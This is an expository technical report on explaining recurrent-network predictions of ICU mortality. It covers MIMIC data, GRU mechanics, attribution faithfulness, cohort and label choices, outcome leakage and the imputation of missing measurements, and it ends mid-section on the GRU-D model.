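# Explaining recurrent-network predictions of death in intensive care

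## The patient record, the recurrent network and what an explanation assigns

Mortality prediction in intensive care means estimating, from measurements already recorded, how likely a patient is to die within a stated period, such as the next 48 hours or the rest of the hospital stay. An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and its staff measure them far more often than patients on an ordinary ward. The resulting data suit a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Such a network can rank patients by risk fairly well, but a clinician cannot tell from its tens of thousands of weights why one patient received a risk of 40% and another 5%. Attribution methods try to explain a prediction by giving each input a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed.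 Whether clinicians have reason to rely on these numbers depends on what they measure.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose gates protect its memory from being overwritten, in 1997. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler alternative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to help translate English into French. The patient data came largely from MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of public databases built by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, trace the series back to a collection of monitor waveforms from over 90 patients,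 with demographics transcribed from paper.

### The record as a grid

A patient's stay becomes a grid with one column for each hour and one row for each variable. Some rows hold vital signs, which are basic bedside measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen saturation. Others hold laboratory tests, mostly on blood samples, such as lactate (which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen), urea nitrogen (which rises when the kidneys fail) and the platelet count. Demographics such as age and sex describe the patient on arrival and stay the same in every column. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical grid, with 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory tests over 48 hours, or 1,344 cells per patient before demographics. When a variable was measured several times within an hour, the cell holds the average.

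Many of those cells are empty. Nurses chart vital signs about once an hour, but a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test, which may happen once or a few times a day. How often something is measured also depends on the treatment. Johnson and colleagues plot the record of one patient admitted after a cardiac arrest, whose temperature was recorded frequently at the start of the stay because staff were controlling it.

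The rows also use different units, so researchers usually standardise each measurement by subtracting the variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If heart rate averages 85 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 15, a reading of 115 becomes +2 and a reading of 85 becomes 0.

Most research on explaining these predictions uses MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. MIMIC-III covers 53,423 adult intensive care stays by 38,597 patients between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). The median stay in intensive care lasted 2.1 days, and 11.5% of hospital admissions ended in death. The database holds vital signs, laboratory results, medications, procedures, billing codes and free-text notes. Version 3.1 of the newer MIMIC-IV, released in October 2024, covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 patients between 2008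 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*).

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years, but MIMIC-IV has new patient identifiers, so researchers can't use them to match patients across the two. A model trained on one database and tested on the other may be tested on some of the patients it was trained on. To disguise personal details, MIMIC-III lists patients over 89 with ages above 300, while MIMIC-IV lists them as 91. A researcher who overlooks the MIMIC-III rule will train the network on impossible ages, which will also make the attributions for age meaningless.

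### From hourly columns to a risk

A GRU keeps its memory as a list of numbers, 150 of them in the network of Tonekaboni and colleagues. The memory starts at zero. At each hour *t* the network combines the new column of the grid, $x_t$, with the memory from the hour before, $h_{t-1}$, in four calculations:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

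$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

*W* and *U* are tables of weights that are learned during training and then stay fixed for every hour and every patient. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The reset gate, $r_t$, controls how much of the old memory enters the third calculation, which produces a candidate for the new memory, $\tilde{h}_t$. The update gate, $z_t$, then sets the mixture of old memory and candidate. When $z_t$ is near 0 the memory barely changes, and when it is near 1 the candidate replaces it. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the equations in this form. Cho and colleagues apply the update gate to the old memory instead, so a value near 1 keeps the old memory.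 Anyone comparing gate values across papers therefore has to check which version each one uses.

One more step turns memory into risk. In the simplest design the network multiplies each memory entry by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and gets the logit, the log-odds of death:

$$\ell_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 10% has a logit of about −2.2, and 90% has a logit of about +2.2. The network repeats these steps for every column, so it gives a new risk estimate every hour.

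Suppose the memory has a single entry, now 0.2, and a sharp fall in blood pressure produces a candidate of 0.9. With an update gate of 0.1, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. With a gate of 0.8, it is 0.76. If the output weight is 3 and the constant is −3, the same measurement gives a risk of 10% with a gate of 0.1 and 33% with a gate of 0.8.

The LSTM is similar but has more parts. It keeps a separate memory cell, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$, in which a forget gate *f* scales the old content and an input gate *i* scales the new. An output gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. Chung and colleagues compared the two designs on music and speech recordings and could not determine which was better, though both clearly outperformed an ungated network on speech. Both designs appear in the ICU literature.

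Recent hours tend to weigh more in either design because each hour's update multiplies the old memory by $1 - z_t$. If the update gate stays at 0.1, 53% of a memory entry's value carries over directly after 6 hours, 8% after 24 hours, and less than 1% after 47. Training can in principle hold a gate near 0 and preserve an early event for days, which Chung and colleagues count among the main strengths of gated networks. Old memory also feeds into each new candidate, which gives early hours a second route to the output. How much a trained network uses either possibility has to be measured.

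In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that the effect of an early input on an LSTM's final output shrinks with the product of all the forget gates in between. They then generated noise with 100 time steps and 100 variables and shifted a block of cells up or down according to the class that the network had to recognise. With the block in the last third of the sequence, the LSTM classified every case correctly. With the block in the first third, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With the block in the middle, it was right in 98.6% of cases, so it must have used the block, yet a map of the output's sensitivity to each cell had no measurable overlap with the block.

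The network failed on the early block, but only the explanation failed on the middle one. These data were artificial, and the second test used brain scans, so the size of the effect in ICU records is still unknown. The same ambiguity applies to ICU records, though. When an attribution map for an ICU patient concentrates on the last few hours, the patient may have changed in those hours, the network's memory of earlier hours may have faded, or the method may have missed something the network used.

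### Two ways a risk can be good

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. If two patients died, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three survived, with 40%, 20% and 10%, there are six pairs. Only one, 30% against 40%, is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank and 1 means perfect ranking. The GRU of Tonekaboni and colleagues reached 0.79.

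The AUROC depends on how a model ranks patients, not on the size of the risks it predicts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although every patient would then seem safe. Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which events occur. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death and about 10 die, it is well calibrated at that level; if 4 die, its estimates there are too high.

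Two models can rank patients almost equally well and still lead to different treatment. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, in 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs were 0.771 and 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, against 110 for QRISK2. An attribution divides up the risk the model predicted, so even a perfect attribution does not correct an overestimate.

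### What an attribution is

The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, which has no memory and adds up weighted inputs to get the logit. There the attribution of input *i* is its weight times the difference between its value and a reference value:

$$a_i = w_i \,(x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}})$$

The reference input is the record against which the method compares the patient. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this formula with the population average as the reference, and derives it from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. With standardised values the average is 0, so the attribution reduces to weight times value. Here is an invented patient, in a model that gives the average patient a logit of −3.0, or a 4.7% risk of death:

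| Input | Weight | Standardised value | Attribution (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure | −0.4 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Platelet count | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | +2.0 |

The attributions sum exactly to the difference between this patient's logit and the reference's. The patient's logit is −1.0, a risk of 27%. Low blood pressure gets a positive attribution because a negative weight multiplies a negative value.

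Attributions depend on the reference, even when the model and the patient stay the same. If the reference is the same patient six hours earlier, when lactate was already +1.5, lactate receives only 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.4. The previous figure, which compares the patient with an average patient, is also correct, so an attribution has no definite meaning without a stated reference.

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that, on the logit scale, the attribution of one input in such a model does not depend on the values of the others. On the probability scale it does, so the same +1.6 from lactate raises the predicted risk of death from 4.7% to about 20% for one patient, from 50% to 83% for another, and from 95% to 99% for a third.

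In a GRU, the effect of a lactate value at hour 10 depends on gates whose settings depend on every other input at that hour and on everything before it, so lactate has no single weight. Integrated gradients and similar methods extend the linear idea to such networks, each with its own rule for handling the interactions. They still produce an attribution map with one number for each hour and variable, and readers can easily assume that each number reflects a fixed weight.

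### The model and the patient

An attribution map can be read as an account of what the model relied on or of what is happening to the patient. For example, urea nitrogen and creatinine both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail, but a model might put all its weight on urea nitrogen and none on creatinine. An attribution that strictly describes the model would then give creatinine zero. A clinician who took that zero as a description of the patient would wrongly conclude that the creatinine result was unremarkable.

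Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied this conflict using linear models with correlated inputs. One way of computing Shapley values credits only the inputs that the model uses, while another also credits inputs that carry information about them. One version worked better for credit risk and the other for a problem in biological discovery, so they argued that the choice depends on the application. Neither version identifies causes. An attribution of +1.6 for lactate means that the model's estimate was higher because of the lactate value, but does not establish whether lowering lactate would help the patient.

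An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. In the kidney example, a map that gives creatinine a large share as an input to the model is unfaithful, no matter how sick the patient's kidneys are.

An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what clinicians know about disease. That same map could look plausible, since creatinine rises in kidney failure.

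Confusing plausibility with faithfulness is risky because an implausible map prompts clinicians to doubt it, while a plausible but unfaithful one does not. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation can deceive users about how a model behaves. Asking clinicians whether a map makes sense tests its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

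Faithfulness is also the harder of the two to check. For the three-input model above, readers can compare the attributions with the weights. A GRU has no single weight for each input, so researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, for language models, the results of such tests can vary across tasks and models, and it still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

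## Setting up the prediction: patients, inputs and the outcome label

An attribution map describes one trained network, and that network depends on which patients' records its builders used, which inputs they gave it and which deaths they trained it to predict. Much of the research on explaining ICU mortality models takes these choices from a single appendix, in which Tonekaboni and colleagues describe the GRU they built to test FIT, their method for explaining changes in risk. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, say they prepared their data in precisely the same way. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, follow the same procedure with two small changes. All of them were testing explanation methods, so they needed a workable mortality model that did not have to be fit for clinical use.

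### Which patients remain

Tonekaboni and colleagues started from adult ICU admissions in MIMIC-III and dropped every patient with at least one variable that was never measured during the 48 hours. That left 22,988 admissions, about 43% of the 53,423 adult stays in the database.

Part of the loss comes from requiring a 48-hour record. Half of all stays in MIMIC-III last less than 2.1 days, and the training data leave out patients who recovered or died too early to have such a record. The network therefore learns to estimate risk at hour 10 only from patients who were still in the unit at hour 48, but a clinician at hour 10 can't know whether a new patient will stay that long.

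The rule about missing variables removes more patients, because it excludes anyone who lacks even one of the required results. Almost everyone in intensive care has a potassium result, but clinicians tend to order lactate when they suspect shock, and albumin or bilirubin when they have reason to check nutrition or the liver. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also used 48-hour episodes from MIMIC-III and kept 28,626 of them. The difference of about 5,600 gives a rough idea of how many patients the rule removes, although the two teams' other selection rules may differ too.

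The patients who remain had more tests than usual, and this shifts the mean used to standardise their values. For example, if lactate averages 1.8 across all ICU patients but 2.4 among those who remain, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups, a patient with a lactate of 2.1 scores +0.2 against all ICU patients and −0.2 against those who remain. In a linear model with a positive weight for lactate, the same patient's attribution for lactate therefore changes sign.

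Some tests of explanations use an even narrower group. In one test, Tonekaboni and colleagues kept only patients whose predicted risk of death changed by more than 0.85 during the 48 hours. The results therefore provide little evidence about patients whose predicted risk stays near 30% throughout.

They used 65% of the admissions for training (about 14,900), 15% for validation (about 3,400) and 20% for testing (about 4,600). One of the network's inputs is whether this is the patient's first ICU admission, so some people appear more than once. If they split the data by admission, the same person could be in both the training and the test data, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy. Yeo and colleagues split their data by patient, which prevents this.

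### Which measurements the network reads

The full set has 32 inputs. Four describe the patient on arrival: age, sex, ethnicity and whether this is a first ICU admission. Eight count as vital signs: heart rate, systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and glucose. The other 20 are laboratory tests: lactate, urea nitrogen, creatinine, bilirubin, albumin, glucose, sodium, potassium, chloride, bicarbonate, anion gap, magnesium, phosphate, haemoglobin, haematocrit, white cells, platelets and three measures of clotting.

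It takes some detective work to establish this. The table in which Tonekaboni and colleagues list their inputs names only 11 laboratory tests, and all 20 appear only in a later table that groups related variables. A comparison of running times gives the number of inputs as 27. Crabbé and van der Schaar report 31 inputs but name 22. Jang and colleagues report 32, and explain that they restored a laboratory variable that had been "inadvertently dropped", without naming it. The simplest way to reconcile the figures is this:

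| Inputs | Likely make-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 8 vital signs and 19 laboratory tests | Tonekaboni and colleagues |
| 31 | the same 27 and 4 facts about the patient on arrival | Crabbé and van der Schaar |
| 32 | the same 31 and the restored laboratory test | Jang and colleagues |

One missing variable out of 32 may barely change the accuracy, but it matters for explanations. The attribution map has no row for a variable that the network never receives, and a reader may assume that variable was unimportant. The omission could also cause rows to be mislabelled. Jang and colleagues refer to lactate as "feature index 9". If the missing variable came before lactate in the list, every later variable moved up one place, and a program that labels rows by number would have put lactate's attributions under another name without an error message.

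The choice of inputs also affects how an explanation method divides credit. Glucose appears twice, as a bedside reading and as a laboratory result. Mean blood pressure can be estimated closely from the systolic and diastolic values, and the international normalised ratio, a clotting measure, is a rescaled version of another, the prothrombin time. A method may split the credit between such near-duplicates, so that each ranks low even though blood sugar or clotting as a whole mattered a good deal. Age and the other facts recorded on arrival are repeated every hour, so they fill 192 of the 1,536 cells in a 32-input map. Age receives 48 attributions, which a reader has to add up to learn how much it counted.

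Published comparisons of explanation methods on "MIMIC-III mortality" use networks that differ in their inputs, their size (150 hidden units for Tonekaboni and colleagues, 200 for Crabbé and van der Schaar) and how missing values were filled in. If a method does well in one paper and badly in another, these differences may be part of the reason.

### Which deaths count

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe their outcome as mortality in the next 48 hours. Crabbé and van der Schaar write of mortality "after the 48 hours", and Jang and colleagues of in-hospital mortality. Three invented patients, each with 48 hours of data already recorded, show how much depends on the wording:

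| Patient | Dies in the next 48 hours | Dies before leaving hospital | Dies at any later time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dies at hour 70 | yes | yes | yes |
| B dies in hospital on day 12 | no | yes | yes |
| C moves to a hospice on day 6 and dies there on day 8 | no | no | yes |

Crabbé and van der Schaar's phrase fits any of the three columns. If all three teams took the label from the original code, at least one of the descriptions is wrong, because death within 48 hours and death in hospital give different labels for patient B.

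Suppose patient A dies within 48 hours, and patient B dies later in the same hospital stay after a slow rise in urea nitrogen. The 48-hour label counts B as a survivor, so training penalises the network for giving B a high risk. The network learns to give less weight to slow signs of organ failure and more to signs of imminent collapse, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure. The in-hospital label counts both patients as deaths, so age and slow decline matter more. A large attribution for urea nitrogen then means that the patient may not leave hospital alive, not that death is close. A clinician might respond to imminent collapse by calling a senior colleague at once, and to a poor long-term outlook by talking to the family about the goals of treatment.

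Staff moved Patient C to a hospice because C was dying, but C counts as a survivor under the in-hospital label. The network may therefore learn to associate the signs that precede a hospice transfer with survival. How often this happens depends on a hospital's discharge habits, which are unrelated to physiology.

The label also sets the baseline risk from which attributions are measured. Suppose that a network trained on in-hospital death gives the average record a risk of 11%, a network trained on death within 48 hours gives it 3%, and both give a particular patient 30%. On the logit scale, the patient's attributions must sum to +1.24 for the in-hospital network and +2.63 for the 48-hour network. Every input may therefore look about twice as important in the 48-hour network, although both networks give the patient the same risk.

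This GRU gives a new risk every hour, so explaining a rise in risk requires knowing which outcome label was used. If the label is death within the next 48 hours, and that window moves with the clock, patient A, who dies at hour 70, is labelled a survivor at hour 10 and a death from hour 22. A's risk should then rise partly because time is passing. If the label is death in hospital, A is labelled a death from the start, and the risk can rise only because the evidence has changed.

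Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, picked out mostly late hours. They explain this partly by the network's short memory and partly by its task of predicting death after the 48-hour window. The second explanation is convincing if patients die soon after the window closes, but much weaker for a death on day 12.

### How accurate the network is

The GRU had an AUROC of 0.7939 ± 0.007, meaning it ranked about one in five pairs of patients wrongly. Tonekaboni and colleagues don't report calibration, so readers can't tell how accurate its predicted risks are.

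Harutyunyan and colleagues published a more widely used benchmark in 2019, which Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) describe and use in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*. The benchmark covers MIMIC-III stays of at least 48 hours and uses 17 variables from the first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. It fixes the test patients in advance so that different teams can compare results. About 11% of the patients die. Bakumenko and colleagues also required at least one clinical note for each patient, which left 2,448 stays for testing.

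| Model | What it reads | Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (Tonekaboni and colleagues) | vital signs, laboratory tests, demographics | death in the next 48 hours | 0.794 |
| LSTM (Bakumenko and colleagues) | the benchmark's 17 variables | death in hospital | 0.855 |
| Transformer (Bakumenko and colleagues) | clinical notes | death in hospital | 0.876 |
| That LSTM and transformer combined | both | death in hospital | 0.891 |
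| Transformer (Yeo and colleagues) | 135 variables, including drugs and fluids | death in hospital | 0.861 |

The LSTM's advantage over the GRU probably comes partly from its inputs. The benchmark includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness by a patient's eye opening, speech and movement. Tonekaboni and colleagues left it out. However, the benchmark lacks lactate, creatinine and platelet count. Only a map for the LSTM can therefore show that a patient was unconscious, and only a map for the GRU can show that the kidneys were failing. The patients and the outcome also differ, so the gap of 0.06 isn't evidence that LSTMs are better than GRUs.

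Bakumenko and colleagues also trained two simpler models on the same 17 variables: an ungated recurrent network (0.836) and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in time (0.829). The LSTM scored higher, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.832 to 0.877, overlaps both of theirs.

Older estimates of mortality in intensive care need no separate explanation, because a doctor can trace how they were calculated. The Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE II) gives points for how far each of 12 measurements was from normal in the first 24 hours, adds points for age and chronic illness, and converts the total into a risk of death. There is little reason to accept a network that is harder to explain if it predicts no better than such a score. APACHE IV, a later version that also uses the diagnosis, reached an AUROC of 0.88 in the study that introduced it. That is well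 above the GRU's 0.79, although the patients were different. Tonekaboni and colleagues report no severity score for their patients, so their results don't show whether the GRU improves on one. A fair test would also have to give both the same data, because a network that reads 48 hours of data has a day's more information than a score computed at 24 hours.

#### Recurrent networks and transformers

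A transformer processes all the measurements together and learns how much each should influence the others, whereas a recurrent network carries a memory forward hour by hour. Recent work doesn't make clear whether this helps predict ICU mortality. The scores of the LSTM with 17 variables and the transformer with 135 differ by only 0.006, and they come from different test patients. Bakumenko and colleagues used a transformer only for the notes, and Yeo and colleagues tested four kinds of transformer and a hybrid but no recurrent network, so neither team compared the two architectures on the same inputs and patients. Bakumenko and colleagues put recent results on MIMIC-III at roughly 0.87 to 0.90 across quite different designs, which suggests that the choice of data matters at least as much as the architecture.

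The architecture matters more for explanations. Four of Yeo and colleagues' five models take each measurement as a separate event with a time attached, so there are no empty cells to fill. Their explanation method scored highest on a test of faithfulness for four of the five models, but on the fifth it scored 0.016, against 0.071 for the best competing method. In 2025, Jang and colleagues still ran their main experiments on a single-layer GRU, in keeping with six earlier papers. Findings from explaining that GRU may not apply to the models that hospitals adopt next.

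### Treatments the network does not read

None of the 32 inputs records a treatment, although treatment data were available. Tonekaboni and colleagues used them to train a second network to predict when patients would receive ventilation or vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Their mortality network can't distinguish a patient whose mean blood pressure is 75 without drugs from one who needs a large dose of norepinephrine to reach 75. It will probably treat that pressure as a sign of low risk in both cases. The map would then accurately reflect how the network made its prediction but give a false picture of the patient on norepinephrine.

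The benchmark's 17 variables only partly avoid this problem. They include the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, which staff set. They don't include sedatives, which lower the Glasgow Coma Scale score, so a large attribution to a low score may reflect sedation rather than the condition of the patient's brain.

Yeo and colleagues include norepinephrine, vasopressin, the sedative propofol and whether the patient is on a breathing tube as inputs. Some of the patterns that their method links to high mortality correspond to shock that requires vasopressors, which a doctor would recognise. But doctors give norepinephrine to the sickest patients, so its positive attribution doesn't mean that the drug raises the risk of death. Also, when staff start a drug because they believe a patient is getting worse, the network's prediction partly reflects their own judgement, and they may mistake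 it for an independent opinion.

### Information from the end of the stay

A researcher who knows how each stay ended can easily leak the outcome into the inputs, most clearly by using a window that covers the last 48 hours before death or discharge. For patients who died, this window may contain the final fall in blood pressure, or the hours after staff and family agreed to stop life support. For survivors, it contains the stable period before transfer to an ordinary ward. Telling the two apart is much easier than predicting death on day two, so the AUROC rises. The attribution map will concentrate on the last few hours and look clinically sensible, because dying patients do have failing vital signs. But nobody at the bedside knows when the last 48 hours have begun, so the model can't be used there with the same accuracy.

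Starting the window at admission removes most of this problem, but a patient who dies at hour 49 was already dying when the last column of the grid was recorded. The usual remedy is to leave a gap of some hours between the last input and the first death counted in the outcome.

Leakage can also come from the way hospitals keep records. Staff assign billing codes after discharge, so a network that uses them as inputs receives diagnoses that nobody had confirmed on day two. Laboratory results can be recorded under the time of the blood draw, although they arrived later. Researchers can use attribution maps to look for such leakage before any clinician sees the maps. If one variable or one hour has most of the attribution for nearly every patient, researchers have good reason to check whether the value was available at the time of the prediction.

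### What to record before computing an explanation

Readers of an attribution map should be able to find a short statement like this invented example: "We included adults in MIMIC-III, one stay per patient, who were still in the unit at hour 54. The inputs were 32 variables from the first 48 hours, in the order listed, and none was a treatment. The outcome was death in hospital between hour 54 and day 30." The published descriptions of the GRU leave each of these details unclear.

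Researchers should report how many patients each selection rule removed and how many of them died, since a rule that removes mostly survivors changes what counts as average. The test results should include calibration and a severity score for the same patients at the same hour. Researchers should also save the trained weights, because retraining on the same data gives a slightly different network, whose maps may also differ.

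The same record should include the rule for filling empty cells. Tonekaboni and colleagues filled missing vital signs with averages and carried laboratory results forward, while Jang and colleagues filled every gap with one constant. Many of the cells to which a map assigns credit contain filled-in values rather than measurements from the patient.

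## Filling in missing measurements and what that does to explanations

A GRU multiplies every input by a weight at every hour, so each cell of the grid must hold a number, even for hours when nobody measured anything. Imputation fills the empty cells, and an attribution method then treats the filled-in values exactly like real measurements. An attribution map can therefore attribute most of a patient's predicted risk to lactate when nearly all the lactate values in the record were copied or estimated.

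### How empty the grid is

In *ISeeU*, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019) trained a convolutional network to predict death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data on 22,413 MIMIC-III patients. They also counted the empty hourly cells for each variable. The last column below multiplies the share of filled cells by 48.

| Variable | Empty hourly cells | Hours with a measurement, average patient |
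|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 8% | 44.4 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 10% | 43.2 |
| Urine output | 33% | 32.1 |
| Temperature | 66% | 16.2 |
| Potassium | 88% | 5.7 |
| Bicarbonate | 93% | 3.5 |
| White cell count | 93% | 3.2 |
| Bilirubin | 98% | 0.8 |

Across all 16 variables that change over time, about two-thirds of the cells were empty. Bilirubin averages less than one measurement per patient, so at least 15% of the patients had no bilirubin result in two days. The grid of Tonekaboni and colleagues is probably emptier, because 20 of its 28 changing variables are laboratory tests.

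The width of the cells also affects how many are empty. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, used hourly cells for data from a children's intensive care unit. They saw no point in shorter cells because nurses record even the most frequent measurements only about once an hour. Half-hour cells would leave about half the heart rate row empty.

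### Why a measurement is missing

Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds of missing data, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) summarises the definitions. A value is missing completely at random if every patient has the same probability of lacking it, as when a laboratory machine breaks down. It is missing at random if that probability depends only on other values in the record. This happens when doctors order lactate because the charted blood pressure is low and skip it when the pressure is normal. It is missing not at random if the probability also depends on something outside the record, such as the missing value itself. This happens when a nurse writes down only abnormal heart rates, or when a doctor orders lactate because a patient's skin looks mottled.

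Researchers can test whether values are missing completely at random. Chen and colleagues fill every empty cell with an impossible value, such as −5 for bilirubin, and train a model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable. If values are missing completely at random, the contribution for −5 should be about zero, but for bilirubin it was not. Telling the other two kinds of missingness apart is much harder, because the evidence needed is in the values that nobody recorded.

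Most gaps in intensive care records reflect a decision by staff. Staff order tests for patients who worry them, so a missing lactate result is mild evidence that the patient looked well. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, found that in MIMIC-III the share of missing values in a patient's record correlated with death, positively for some variables and negatively for others. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (*BMJ*, 2018) found that for most of the laboratory tests they compared in hospital records, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

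Lipton and colleagues measured how much a network can learn from gaps in the measurements alone. They used 10,401 stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles to train and test LSTMs that recognise 128 diagnoses from 13 variables. One LSTM received only a grid of ones and zeros marking which values were missing, and its average AUROC across the diagnoses was 0.783. An LSTM given the measurements without the grid reached 0.813, and one given both reached 0.825. For end-stage kidney disease, the grid alone gave a higher AUROC (0.904) than the measurements alone (0.855), although the test data included only about 25 children with the disease. These figures don't carry over directly to adult mortality because the outcome was diagnosis and the patients were children, but they are a reason not to assume that gaps are uninformative.

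Gaps in the record can also depend on the treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of albumin, a fluid that hospitals use as a more expensive alternative to salt solutions. Because of its cost, patients who receive it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Among patients who receive salt solution, only the most severe cases have the code. A researcher who compares only coded patients will therefore overestimate the benefit of albumin.

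All this counts against discarding incomplete records, as Tonekaboni and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues consider discarding them safe only when few values are missing and those are missing completely at random, and laboratory tests in intensive care meet neither condition.

### Ways to fill an empty cell

Mean filling puts the variable's average, taken over all measurements in the training data, into every empty cell. Tonekaboni and colleagues used it for vital signs. It distorts heart rate little, because few cells are empty, but it can distort temperature much more. The average temperature in the *ISeeU* data is 37.0 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.86. If a nurse records 39.5 °C every three hours in a patient with a steady fever, the network receives standardized hourly values of +2.9, 0, 0, +2.9, 0, 0, and so on. The patient's fever never changed, but the record now contains a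 spike every three hours, and a method that explains hourly changes in risk may attribute a change to each spike.

Forward filling repeats the last measurement until a new one arrives. Tonekaboni and colleagues used it for laboratory tests. Lipton and colleagues defend it by arguing that staff repeat a test about as often as they expect its value to change, so an old potassium result is usually still roughly right. The argument is weaker when staff stop testing for another reason, for example because they have agreed with the family to withdraw treatment.

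Forward filling also needs a rule for the hours before the first measurement. Lipton and colleagues insert the median of the training data. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez fill backwards, copying the first result into the earlier hours, and use the average only for patients with no result. Backward filling is tolerable in their model, which makes a single prediction at hour 48. In a network that predicts risk every hour, it would leak future data, because the prediction for hour 3 would use a blood sample that staff had not yet taken. Tonekaboni and colleagues, whose GRU predicts every hour, don't say how they filled those early hours.

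The simplest method is to fill every gap with the same constant. Jang and colleagues did this for the whole grid but do not report the constant. Zero is an obvious candidate, and it would represent the average if inserted after standardisation, but a lactate or blood pressure of zero if inserted before. Deletion tests have the same ambiguity because they need a replacement value for each input they remove. Units cause a similar problem in *ISeeU*. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez filled remaining gaps in the fraction of inspired oxygen with a "normal value" of 0.2, which is about right for room air, but their measured values are percentages with an average of 50. If their program inserted 0.2 without converting it, the network's input showed these patients breathing almost no oxygen.

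#### Telling the network which cells were empty

Missingness indicators add a second grid of the same size that marks which cells were filled in, which none of these rules does. Lipton and colleagues write 1 for a filled cell and 0 for a measured one. Che and colleagues write 1 for a measured cell, and this report follows their convention. They also add a third grid with the time since each variable's last measurement. A network with 28 changing variables then receives 4,032 numbers per patient instead of 1,344, and an attribution method scores each one.

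Che and colleagues went further and built the gaps into the network itself. Their GRU-D (D for decay) starts from two observations about the body. A variable that nobody has measured for a long time has probably drifted back towards its usual level, and an old measurement should gradually lose influence. For variable *d* at hour *t*, let $m_t^d$ be the indicator, $\delta_t^d$ the time since the last measurement, $x_{t'}^d$ the value measured then and $\bar{x}^d$ the average. The network computes a decay factor between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix the old value with the average:

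$$\gamma_t^d = \exp\big(-\max(0,\; w_d\,\delta_t^d + b_d)\big)$$

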